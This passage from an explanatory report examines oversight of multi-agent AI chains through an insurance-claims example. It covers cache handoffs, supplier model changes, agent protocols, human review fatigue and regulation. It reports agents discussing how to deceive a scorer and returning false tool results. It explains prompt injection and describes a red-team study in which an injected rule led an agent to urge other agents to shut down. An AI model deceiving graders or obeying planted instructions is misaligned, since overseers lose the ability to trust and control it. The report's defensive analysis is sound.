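Copies of one model can use one another's caches directly, but different models need a translator. In Fu and colleagues' method, both models first read the same input. The software then matches up their tokens, since the models may split words differently, and pairs their layers from the last one backwards. For each layer n of the receiving model, a small neural network called a fuser takes the receiver's cache Cₙ and the sender's matching cache Sₙ, and the software adds the fuser's output to the receiver's own cache:

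new cache = Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, Sₙ)

A learned switch determines which layers receive this addition. The receiver then writes its answer using the new cache. Training changes only the fuser, not the two models. When Fu and colleagues replaced the receiver's cache with the translated one instead of adding to it, average accuracy was 20.7%, worse than guessing among four options.

With a very small receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, the method scored 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher than text messages, depending on the sender. It was also 2.5 times as fast on average, mainly because the sender didn't have to generate text.

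Part of this advantage comes from the trained fuser. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, average accuracy across four benchmarks was 48.0%, compared with 42.6% for text. When the receiver's own model was also the sender, accuracy was 46.4%. A second model's knowledge therefore accounted for only about 1.5 points of the 5.4-point gain.

In a chain like LatentMAS, the cache grows with each agent. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) aims to keep it smaller by passing on only the key layers. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) describes methods that give different model families a shared internal space without retraining them.

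No commercial product is publicly known to connect its agents in this way. The experiments described here used small open models, whose caches researchers can read and change. An insurer that buys access to a commercial model usually gets only text back. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers a related development inside a single model, OpenAI's use of looped transformers, which run a state through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. Several safety experts fear that OpenAI's choice will encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning people can't read at all.

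### What a reviewer would lose

| Task | Text handoff | Cache handoff |
|---|---|---|
| See which date the document reader passed on | Read the record | Have a model write text from the cache, which may not match what the assessor uses |
| Check the date before the assessor starts | Compare the record with the form | No written date to compare |
| Correct the date | Overwrite one field | Run the document reader again |
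| Test whether the date drove the decision | Change the date and rerun | Change the form and rerun |

Fu and colleagues suggest that cache handoffs could improve privacy because they expose less of the content as text, but this would also keep the insurer's clerk from reading that content.

The one benefit of a cache handoff for the burst-pipe claim is that the assessor would also receive the document reader's internal representation of the form, because LatentMAS passes on the cache of everything the earlier agents read. But the insurer can give the assessor the form itself, which the clerk can also read.

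To make LatentMAS easier to inspect, Zou and colleagues added a "debug mode". Each agent still passes on its internal state, but also writes a text answer from the same context for a person to read. They checked these texts by hand in 100 cases. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was correct, and wrong in 18 of the 20 where it was wrong.

They conclude that the text is a reliable probe. The result shows that the text and the final answer tend to be right or wrong together, but this could also happen because both come from the same model working on the same problem. A better test would be to change one fact in an agent's internal state and check whether the text changes to match.

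The mode could still serve as an alarm, though a less reliable one than the 18 out of 20 suggests. The full system answered 95.2% of these questions correctly, so wrong answers are much rarer in normal use than in the sample. At that accuracy, only about 55% of wrong texts would come with a wrong final answer.

### Do readable messages make a chain easier to inspect?

In the insurance chain, the document reader can affect the decision only through text that the insurer can store, compare with the form and change. A single large model may write out its reasoning, but its answer can still depend on something the reasoning omits, as the hint experiment showed.

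Text has also helped investigators in practice. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning found many cases of cheating. In the OpenAI incident, agents openly discussed in their reasoning how to deceive the scorer, and the search for agents that disguised their reasoning found none. If the agents had exchanged caches instead of text, the investigators could not have sorted the messages by subject or traced a request from one agent to another by reading it.

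But readable messages can make people think they understand more than they do. After two visits to OpenAI, the investigators had read many messages and still weren't sure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. They also hadn't discovered that some of the tool results they had seen were false. Readers can't tell from the wording alone that a result is false or that a summary is too charitable.

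The evidence supports using messages to establish what passed between agents, especially when the insurer can compare them with a form or a tool log. It gives much less support for using them to explain why an agent acted. It also doesn't justify splitting a job among agents just to make the work readable, because each handoff can lose information. None of these studies had reviewers look for the same mistake in both a chain's messages and a single model's reasoning, so they don't show which is easier to inspect.

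An insurer can at least measure how well its own reviewers catch errors. It could take 50 old traces, change a date or delete a warning in half of them, and mix all 50 into the ordinary work of its clerks and AI readers. The share of altered traces they catch would be a better guide to their performance than their confidence after reading.

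## Calling AI systems that someone else runs

A clerk can read the insurer's traces because the insurer runs the harness that stores them. The insurer might replace its own document reader with another company's service. The harness would then send each scanned form to the supplier's application programming interface (API), the address where one company's software accepts requests from another's, and get a record back. The trace would contain the form and the record, but nothing about how the supplier produced the record.

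### What stays on the supplier's side

When an insurer sends a form to a supplier's AI system through an API, the supplier may use one model or a chain of its own, and it may send the form on to other companies. If the record that comes back has the wrong date, the insurer can still catch the error by comparing the record with the form. It can trace the error to the supplier's API, but not to the step that misread the date.

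The insurer may not know which model replied, either. Gateways such as OpenRouter give access to more than 500 models from over 60 providers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider could serve a compressed copy of a model to save money, or switch to a smaller model at busy times. The paper doesn't claim to have caught a provider doing either.

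A provider can also cut a reply short without giving a reason. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) asked an agent called Quinn about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a model hosted by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It found the information, but its reply stopped mid-sentence with "An unknown error occurred". The same thing happened when they asked about research on censorship in language models. *Agents of Chaos*, their paper, attributes the failures to the provider's political restrictions, which is plausible, although the error message doesn't confirm it. A harness that ignored the error would pass an incomplete report to the next agent.

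### Models that change behind the same name

Providers often let customers request a fixed version of a model, and customers tend to assume that it will stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues tested this assumption by sending the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each one model at one provider) every hour for more than four months. They asked for one token back, along with log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens.

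These numbers vary a little even when the model doesn't change, because providers process requests together with other customers' requests and on different machines. So the researchers compared averages. If āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in one set of replies and b̄ᵢ is its average in the next, and there are n tokens, the distance between the sets is

S = (1/n) × Σ|āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

They compared each day's 24 replies with the next day's, and flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

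Researchers monitoring 29 endpoints found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came independently at that rate, a chain that called four outside models would have only about a 3% chance of going a year without a change. Providers differed a lot. Fireworks averaged 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years of monitoring, which is still compatible with a rate of about 0.4 per endpoint per year.

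Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A change may not matter to customers. One of the 37 looks like a superficial change in how the software labelled tokens, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. An insurer that depends on such a model could avoid a provider's changes by running its own copy.

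A system's behaviour can also change when its model doesn't. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents from 2025 in which users of X got a version of the chatbot Grok with altered standing instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Detecting a change from outside

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats change detection as a statistical test of whether the model's parameters are the same at two times. The test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change, and it has to be cheap enough to run often.

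Chauvin and colleagues compared three such tests on 290 deliberately altered copies of five small models. Their own test, which uses log-probabilities, had an average AUROC of 0.915. A test that asks 100 multiple-choice algebra questions averaged 0.878, and one that compares the wording of longer replies averaged 0.670. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap, so the averages don't clearly show which is better. The difference was larger for subtle changes. When the researchers deleted some of a model's weights, the log-probability test reliably detected the loss of about one in a thousand, whereas the algebra test did so only when about one in 16 were deleted.

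The two methods also differ in cost. At the GPT-4.1 prices used in the paper, hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year with the letter "x" and $332 with the algebra questions. But the "x" method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned. A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and treat them differently.

The insurer could use the cheap test to detect changes in the supplier's system, if the supplier allows it. To find out whether a change affects claims, the insurer has to send claim forms to the system.

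### A fixed set of forms

A regression test reruns old cases to see whether something that used to work has stopped working. Suppose the insurer knows from long experience that the supplier's reader gets 5% of forms wrong. The insurer keeps a set of old forms with their correct records, sends the forms to the reader again, and counts the errors. It raises an alarm if the count is so high that it would occur less than 5% of the time if the reader hadn't changed. The test's power is the probability of an alarm when the reader has become worse.

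| Forms in the set | Errors that trigger an alarm | False alarms if nothing changed | Power if errors rise to 7% | Power if errors rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2.8% | 16% | 55% |
| 300 | 22 | 4.9% | 44% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63 | 3.9% | 82% | Over 99% |

These figures follow from the binomial distribution. With 100 forms, the insurer expects five errors. A reader that hasn't changed would make nine or more errors 6.3% of the time and ten or more 2.8% of the time, so the alarm has to be set at ten. But a reader whose error rate had doubled would still make fewer than ten errors almost half of the time. A test on 100 forms that doesn't set off the alarm is therefore weak evidence that the reader hasn't changed.

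Because the forms stay the same, the insurer can learn more by comparing the results form by form. Suppose errors on 300 forms rise from 15 to 21, one short of triggering the alarm. If six forms went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, that is stronger evidence that the reader has changed than the totals alone. If the reader had not changed, each form that switched would be equally likely to switch either way, so the probability of all six getting worse would be 1/2⁶, or 1.6%.

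A random set can still miss a serious fault in a rare type of form. Suppose 1% of forms have a date like 03/04/2026, and the supplier's new version reads them all in the American order. A set of 300 would contain about three such forms, and three extra errors would seldom trigger an alarm. The insurer should add 20 of these forms as a separate group, where the same fault would be obvious.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An insurer that ran the 300-form test every week would get about 2.5 false alarms a year even if the reader never changed. Repeating the test before calling the supplier would remove most of them.

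### How a request reaches another company's agent

Two open protocols standardise these calls. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, and Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025. MCP connects AI applications to tools and data, while A2A lets independent agents communicate with each other (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation has hosted both protocols since August 2026.

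An application that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gets a list of tools from a server, then sends a request that names a tool and supplies the inputs. The server returns a result. The 28 July 2026 version removed the opening exchange and the session that used to tie requests together. Every request now carries the protocol version and the caller's capabilities, according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to keep information between calls issues a reference, which the caller sends back as an ordinary input. This should make a stored request easier to understand without the exchanges that came before it.

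With A2A, the calling agent first reads an agent card, a public file that lists the other agent's address, skills and login method. It then sends a message, and the other agent can open a task with an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed". The caller can check on the task, receive updates or cancel it.

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| What the caller can read beforehand | The list of tools | The agent card |
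| What comes back | The tool's result | Messages, the task's state and its output |
| Identity | Callers should identify themselves in each request | The card can carry a signature |
| Help with logging | Each request carries its own context, but the built-in logging feature is on its way out | Task identifiers, with optional OpenTelemetry support in the software kits |

Neither arrangement requires the supplier to show how it produced the answer. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the agents as "potentially opaque" and lets them work together without access to one another's internal workings. This protects a supplier's trade secrets, but an insurer can follow the standard and still learn nothing about the supplier's subcalls. The version number in a request identifies the protocol version, so it stays the same when the supplier changes the model.

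The card is also weak evidence of quality. The supplier writes the descriptions of the agent's skills, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines a skill as a largely descriptive concept, a set of behaviours that the agent is likely to succeed at.

### What a signature on a card proves

A signature ties the text of a card to a secret key, so the signature no longer matches if anyone changes the address on the card. Ghumare (2026) writes in *A2A v1.0* that signing protects the card's integrity but doesn't settle identity, because the caller must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. A fraudster can sign a card with a key of his own, so Ghumare's account is a better guide than the Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations lands in major cloud platforms*, which presents signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification".

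Signing is also optional. In the agent framework AG2, servers can leave cards unsigned, and clients can separately skip checking signatures, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. Even a signed card doesn't authenticate the replies that follow. *Confidential Agent Messaging* (2026), a draft proposal from July, would require receivers to verify signatures and reject expired or repeated messages.

Both protocols leave gaps in the records. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* reports that the July version deprecates MCP's logging feature, with a twelve-month window before removal. Ghumare notes that a request sent over A2A can now reach an agent that makes its own MCP calls, and that each layer keeps separate traces. The insurer can record its own half under the A2A task identifier, but it needs the supplier's help to join that record to the supplier's half.

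A2A has rules for passing permissions along a chain. An agent that needs a password or an approval can pause its task and ask its caller, which can in turn ask its own caller. The password should then go through a separate channel, because every agent in the chain could read it in a message. Permission given for one interruption must not automatically cover later ones.

### Text that a model takes as an instruction

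A conventional database keeps commands separate from data, but a language model receives the insurer's instructions, the supplier's reply and the words on a claim form as one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark which part is which, but the labels are tokens too, and the model has only learned to give some text more weight. So it may follow an instruction in a document as if the model's owner had written it. Exploiting this is usually called prompt injection. Shapira and colleagues consider it a structural feature of these systems rather than a bug that could be patched.

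In a single call, the damage depends on what the model can do. If a document reader can only return a record, a misleading sentence can at worst produce a false record. In a chain, the next agent may treat that record as the insurer's own information, although part of it came from a stranger. That agent may also be able to do things the document reader can't, such as send letters or move money. An outside instruction could also lose the record of where it came from as it passes between agents, as the notes in *Silence Is Endorsement* lost the marks showing they were unverified. If an agent saves the instruction to memory, the instruction can affect later claims as well.

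Agent cards carry this risk before any work starts. Ghumare warns that a card's descriptions and examples go into the calling model's input, so a caller should treat the card as untrusted text.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* is one of the few studies in which agents faced this kind of outside text over days instead of in a short test. Shapira and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory, a chat server and the ability to run commands. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the attempt failed or the agents resisted.

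Several of the cases involved one agent affecting another:

- One agent read its own messages in a shared channel as those of a second copy of itself. It posted its source code so that it could compare the two, and sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.
- A researcher asked two agents to keep replying to each other. They went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.
- Another researcher persuaded an agent to keep a link to a set of rules that the researcher could still edit. The agent followed rules added later, including one to try to get other agents to shut down, and passed the link to another agent without anyone telling it to.

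The 60,000 tokens in the second case would cost at most 72 cents at the GPT-4.1 prices in Chauvin and colleagues' study. The more serious problem is that no agent had a reason to stop. The third case shows how outside control can spread through ordinary cooperation, although the paper doesn't report that the agent that received the link obeyed the rules.

Contact between agents also helped at times. One agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like an attempt to probe their files, and the second agent became more cautious. In another case, two agents correctly rejected an email claiming that someone had taken over their owner's accounts. But each took the other's agreement as support, and they checked the claim by asking the account that had supposedly been taken over, where a real thief could have answered.

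The eleven cases don't give a failure rate, because the total number of attempts is unknown. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to establish that such failures exist, for which one example is enough, and that they didn't record every failed attempt. Several researchers had failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded. The agents also had far more freedom than most businesses would allow, with no restrictions on their tools, and people prompted most of their actions.

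A red team could estimate the success rate of its own attacks by fixing the number of attempts in advance and recording every result. The insurer still couldn't use that rate to predict how often it will suffer an attack, because a real attacker can keep trying until something works and then repeat it.

### What to ask of a supplier

A contract can require the provider to give notice before it changes the service. The clause should cover standing instructions, hardware and subcontracted models as well as the model's version, because notice of version changes alone wouldn't have covered the Grok incidents. It should also require the provider to keep the old service available for a few weeks, so that the insurer can run its fixed set of forms on both the old and new services. The replies that Chauvin and colleagues got from Lambda and Nebius suggest that outsiders can't count on an explanation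 afterwards. The insurer still needs its own tests, because it can't enforce the notice requirement if it doesn't detect unannounced changes.

Access to logs is harder to get because they may contain trade secrets or other customers' data. The supplier might more readily agree to a narrower clause that requires it to keep the records of every run for a fixed period and, when the insurer disputes a claim, to hand over the records for that task, including any subcalls.

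If the supplier signed each record together with the request, the time and the model's version, it couldn't later deny having sent the date 4 March. The signature wouldn't show that the date was right or that the named model had produced it. Cryptographers have ways to prove which model ran, but Chauvin and colleagues report that one, zkLLM, takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Another, TOPLOC, needs much less computation but requires the provider's cooperation.

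Limited permissions do more to contain misleading text, because they work even when the supplier is careless or the text misleads its model. The outside reader needs only the one form, not the owner's bank details or the insurer's other files. The harness can discard everything in the reply except a date, an amount and a cause from a fixed list. An instruction to the assessor won't fit in a date field, though the date can still be wrong.

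Before signing a contract, the insurer will want to know how the supplier tested its agent. Public information on this has been poor. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers generally published plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety and risk management. The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), documents 30 systems and has separate categories for evaluation and safety. It concentrates on the most widely used products, so a small supplier whose agent reads insurance forms probably won't be in it.

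The insurer can still send such a supplier a questionnaire based on the index's six categories. In the evaluation section, it should ask how many documents the supplier used in testing, how many were handwritten, and how many had dates that mean different things in Britain and America.

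## Deciding which steps people must still review

Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims a day, and each claim produces 20 intermediate outputs, counting drafts and tool results. At one minute each, reading them all would take about 3,300 hours a day, or full-time work for more than 400 people. It may take even longer if readers have to find the original forms. The insurer can pay people to read only a small share of the outputs, so it has to choose which ones, and whether people read them before or after the chain acts.

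### Five ways to spend the reading time

The table uses invented figures to compare five arrangements. Each claim involves eight actions, most of them database queries. Every claim ends in a letter, and 8,000 of the 10,000 claims also end in a payment. The flagged cases come from the gate in the earlier cost example, which compares each record with the form. On 10,000 claims, the gate would raise 180 real alarms and 294 false ones.

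| Arrangement | What people read | Hours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before every action | 80,000 actions a day, one minute each | 1,333 a day | Nearly all requests are harmless, so approving becomes a habit |
| Approval before actions that nobody can undo | 18,000 letters and transfers a day, one minute each | 300 a day | A wrong refusal looks fine to a reader without the form |
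| Review of flagged cases | 474 claims a day, five minutes each | 40 a day | Nobody sees what the gate misses |
| Random audit | 300 claims, 20 minutes each | 100 per audit | The letters and payments have already gone out |
| Review of the final output alone | 10,000 letters a day, one minute each | 167 a day | The letter may not show the wrong date |

If people must approve every action, they spend most of their hours on database queries that can't hurt anyone. Limiting approval to letters and transfers cuts the work by more than three quarters, but it still takes about 38 people, and one minute per approval leaves them little time to do more than open the form. Reviewing only flagged cases takes five people and gives them a reason to look closely at each claim. The gate would still miss 20 wrong records a day, and the insurer could estimate the number of such mistakes only from the random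 audit.

### What 300 clean claims can show

As in the test of a single step, if auditors check 300 randomly chosen claims and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance that all 300 would be right would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. In general, when a sample of n claims has no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. If the auditors find one mistake in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

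An error rate just below 1% would still mean almost 100 wrong claims a day. The audit also counts all mistakes equally. If 1% of claims contain an ordinary mistake costing £100, and one claim in 10,000 sends £50,000 to the wrong person, the ordinary mistakes cost £10,000 a day and the rare ones cost an average of £50,000 a day. But an audit of 300 claims has only a 3% chance of including a rare one. For a 95% chance, the auditors would have to read about 30,000 claims, which would take 10,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

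The insurer can do much better if it knows where the expensive mistakes could occur. If only 50 claims a day pay more than £20,000, people can read all of those in about 17 hours and audit a random sample of the rest. The sample should include refusals as well as payments. The audit also needs to be repeated, because a clean result in March is weak evidence about a document reader that the supplier replaced in June.

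### How well people review

All of these figures assume that reviewers notice what is wrong with the claims they read. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes and overlook evidence against it, makes that doubtful, and so does habit. Claude Code asks users for permission before it runs many commands, and they approve 97% of these requests according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), or 93% according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

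Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work. A plan is probably easier to judge than an isolated command, although users may also reject a plan that contains no mistakes because it isn't what they wanted. Many users had stopped checking commands altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

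To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. An automated check that uses a language model to judge each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%.

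Testers also did worse as their sessions went on, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A clerk who approves one letter a minute reaches 50 in less than an hour.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers at work might be more careful. Anthropic also sells the product that the result favours, and a clearly dangerous command is the kind its check was built to detect. The check did somewhat worse on 52 risky actions that Claude had really attempted inside the company, missing 17% of them according to Anthropic. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

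Weak reviewing also makes audits less reliable. If auditors noticed mistakes only as often as those testers did, an audit of 300 claims that found no mistakes would show only that the error rate was below about 7%. Auditors who spend 20 minutes on each claim with the form in front of them should do far better, but the insurer should test them with altered traces, as it does its other reviewers.

Experienced users seem to move from approving actions to watching for problems. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. A summary on the personal wiki jc-aiwiki adds that this share rises to over 40% with experience, while the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Interrupting works when a programmer can see a long task going wrong, but it wouldn't help with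 a bank transfer that takes a second.

Supervising AI also tires people. Alberto's *How to Stop AI Agents From Frying Your Brain* describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 American workers in which the amount of oversight AI required was the strongest predictor of mental fatigue. The 14% of AI users who reported this kind of exhaustion also reported 39% more major errors at work. The survey can't show whether supervision caused the errors, since people in difficult jobs may both supervise more and make more mistakes.

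Human review could borrow an idea from the automated check, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic found that the explanations could lead it to a bad decision. The insurer could likewise show its clerk the form and the policy first, ask her for the date and the sum, and only then show her what the assessor decided.

### Twice as many code changes

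The best evidence of what happens to human review when AI multiplies the work comes from one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

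The company reached its target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. Some of the rise may have had causes other than AI. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that adopting AI and continuing to use it increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46.

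The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers may still have read the code they approved silently, since good code may need no comment. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed must have grown about ninefold, because their share rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled.

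The usual measures of quality hardly changed. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is reasonable evidence that quality didn't collapse, because developers would have had to undo more of the new code if it had often broken things within days.

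The study by He and colleagues is much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same. The merge rate measures how many changes reviewers accept, so it becomes uninformative once they are more lenient. Changes are undone only if someone notices a problem, and fewer people were reading the code. Neither the merge rate nor the rate of undone changes covers security holes, service failures or code that people will later struggle to understand. Bug-fix pull requests per developer also grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones.

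An insurer would have a similar problem if it relied on the share of decisions it later reversed. Owners who receive too much seldom complain, and an owner who gets a confidently worded refusal letter may believe it.

Reviewers in the study didn't seem to neglect AI-written code in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. So the fall in human review seems to come from the amount of work rather than its AI origin.

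Studies of public code partly agree. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that had no trace of AI. The median gap in human review rates between these and AI pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The review rate was lowest for contributors classed as fleet operators, falling below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

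*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments, as they did at the company that He and colleagues studied. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review, and that contributors who didn't own the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. An insurer might expect the opposite, because a change from someone who knows the code less well should get more attention.

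### Whether a person should stay in the loop

Tom Davenport, co-author of a book on AI agents, argues that society should outlaw large groups of them. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), he accepts small groups but doubts that people can keep track of more than perhaps ten agents. He cites the 1,200 OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident and a Google DeepMind article whose authors say that shared rules work only where monitoring is easy. They hope that agents will monitor one another but admit that nobody has solved how. Davenport thinks that until someone does, people have to do the monitoring, and they can't do it for a large group.

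METR's investigators needed AI to read the agents' messages, so they would have reason to share Davenport's worry. But he gives no measurement to support the figure of ten, and the number of agents is a poor guide to whether anyone can follow them. The insurer has only four agents, and no person can follow the 200,000 outputs they produce in a day. A ban would also need to define a swarm. The CBS News article *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* describes one as a group of AIs working towards a shared goal, which would include hospital agents that retrieve patient records and coordinate admissions. A narrower rule might cover agents that can message one another freely and act on systems outside their owner's control.

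Anthropic's results instead support replacing tired reviewers with automated checks. The case is strong for actions that look dangerous, such as deleting a database, because a check can recognise them from the command. It is weaker for the burst-pipe claim, because a letter that refuses a claim and cites the right clause isn't a dangerous action, and a check that judges only the action would let it through. Even for commands, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

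Others propose that people supervise trends and exceptions instead of single outputs. He et al. advise companies to decide beforehand which changes may skip human review, set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and monitor which code people no longer read. Suppose the insurer normally refuses about 40 claims a day because the loss came before cover began, and a new version of the document reader adds 30 more by reading dates in the American order. The daily count normally varies by about six, so a manager watching it would notice the jump on the first day, but she would miss a single misread form among the usual 40.

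Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) defines oversight as supervising agents so that people can recognise and deal with the agents' failures. Reviewing trends and exceptions meets that standard only for failures that change a count or trigger an alarm. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many serious mistakes do neither, which the insurer can estimate from its random audits.

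For the insurer, a mixture makes the most sense. The hours below use the earlier invented figures.

| What people read | Claims a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the gate flags | 474 | 40 |
| Payments above £20,000, before the money leaves | 50 | 17 |
| Refusals because the loss came before cover began, before the letter leaves | 40 | 3 |
| Randomly chosen claims, including refusals | 30 | 10 |

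This takes about nine people instead of more than 400. The flooded homeowner's claim would fall in the third row, and a clerk would have five minutes to compare her form with the plumber's invoice and notice that the dates conflict. The randomly selected claims add up to an audit of 300 every ten working days. If reviewers keep finding the same kind of mistake in them, the insurer should add a row for it.

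### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal duties on logging and human oversight, but they apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't explicitly require a log to contain the text of every handoff, so a chain could have a lawful log that doesn't show which step changed a date.

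Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules don't require a person to read every output. The Act comes closest to requiring that for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

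The EU has deferred these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not the handling of home-insurance claims, so these articles would probably not apply to the burst-pipe chain even after 2027.

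British data-protection law is more likely to help the owner. People can contest a decision and ask for a person to intervene if the decision affects them significantly and no person was meaningfully involved in it. Refusing the owner £4,000 would probably count as a significant effect. A clerk who approves letters all day without seeing the forms may not count as meaningful involvement, so adding such a clerk to the chain wouldn't necessarily remove the owner's right.

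Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit what agents can do, name the people responsible for them, and require human approval at important checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general framework for managing AI risk, also voluntary. In early 2026, NIST asked for public comment on the security of AI agents and started an initiative on standards for them.

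On 10 August 2026, the Australian industry department published a more detailed analysis, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). It sorts systems by who governs the agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents, and the paper's examples include an internal claims-processing pipeline. Under federated governance, several organisations follow an agreed set of rules. In open environments, no central authority governs the agents. Which controls are available, and who can use them, depends on the category. The insurer can stop its own assessor at any moment, but it needs the supplier's agreement to change how an outside document reader works.

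The report lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines. It creates no duties, makes no policy recommendations, and states that its publication doesn't commit the government to any course of action.

### Who answers for a letter that nobody read

The insurer is responsible to the owner for the refusal, whether or not a person read it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably, no matter who or what makes the decision. If the supplier's reader caused the mistake, the insurer may be able to recover its losses under its contract with the supplier, but it still has to pay the claim.

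A company may be liable for what its AI system tells customers even if no person wrote it, as a Canadian case shows. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. The decision doesn't bind British courts, and it concerned one chatbot, not a chain, but the involvement of more AI systems would hardly have strengthened the airline's argument.

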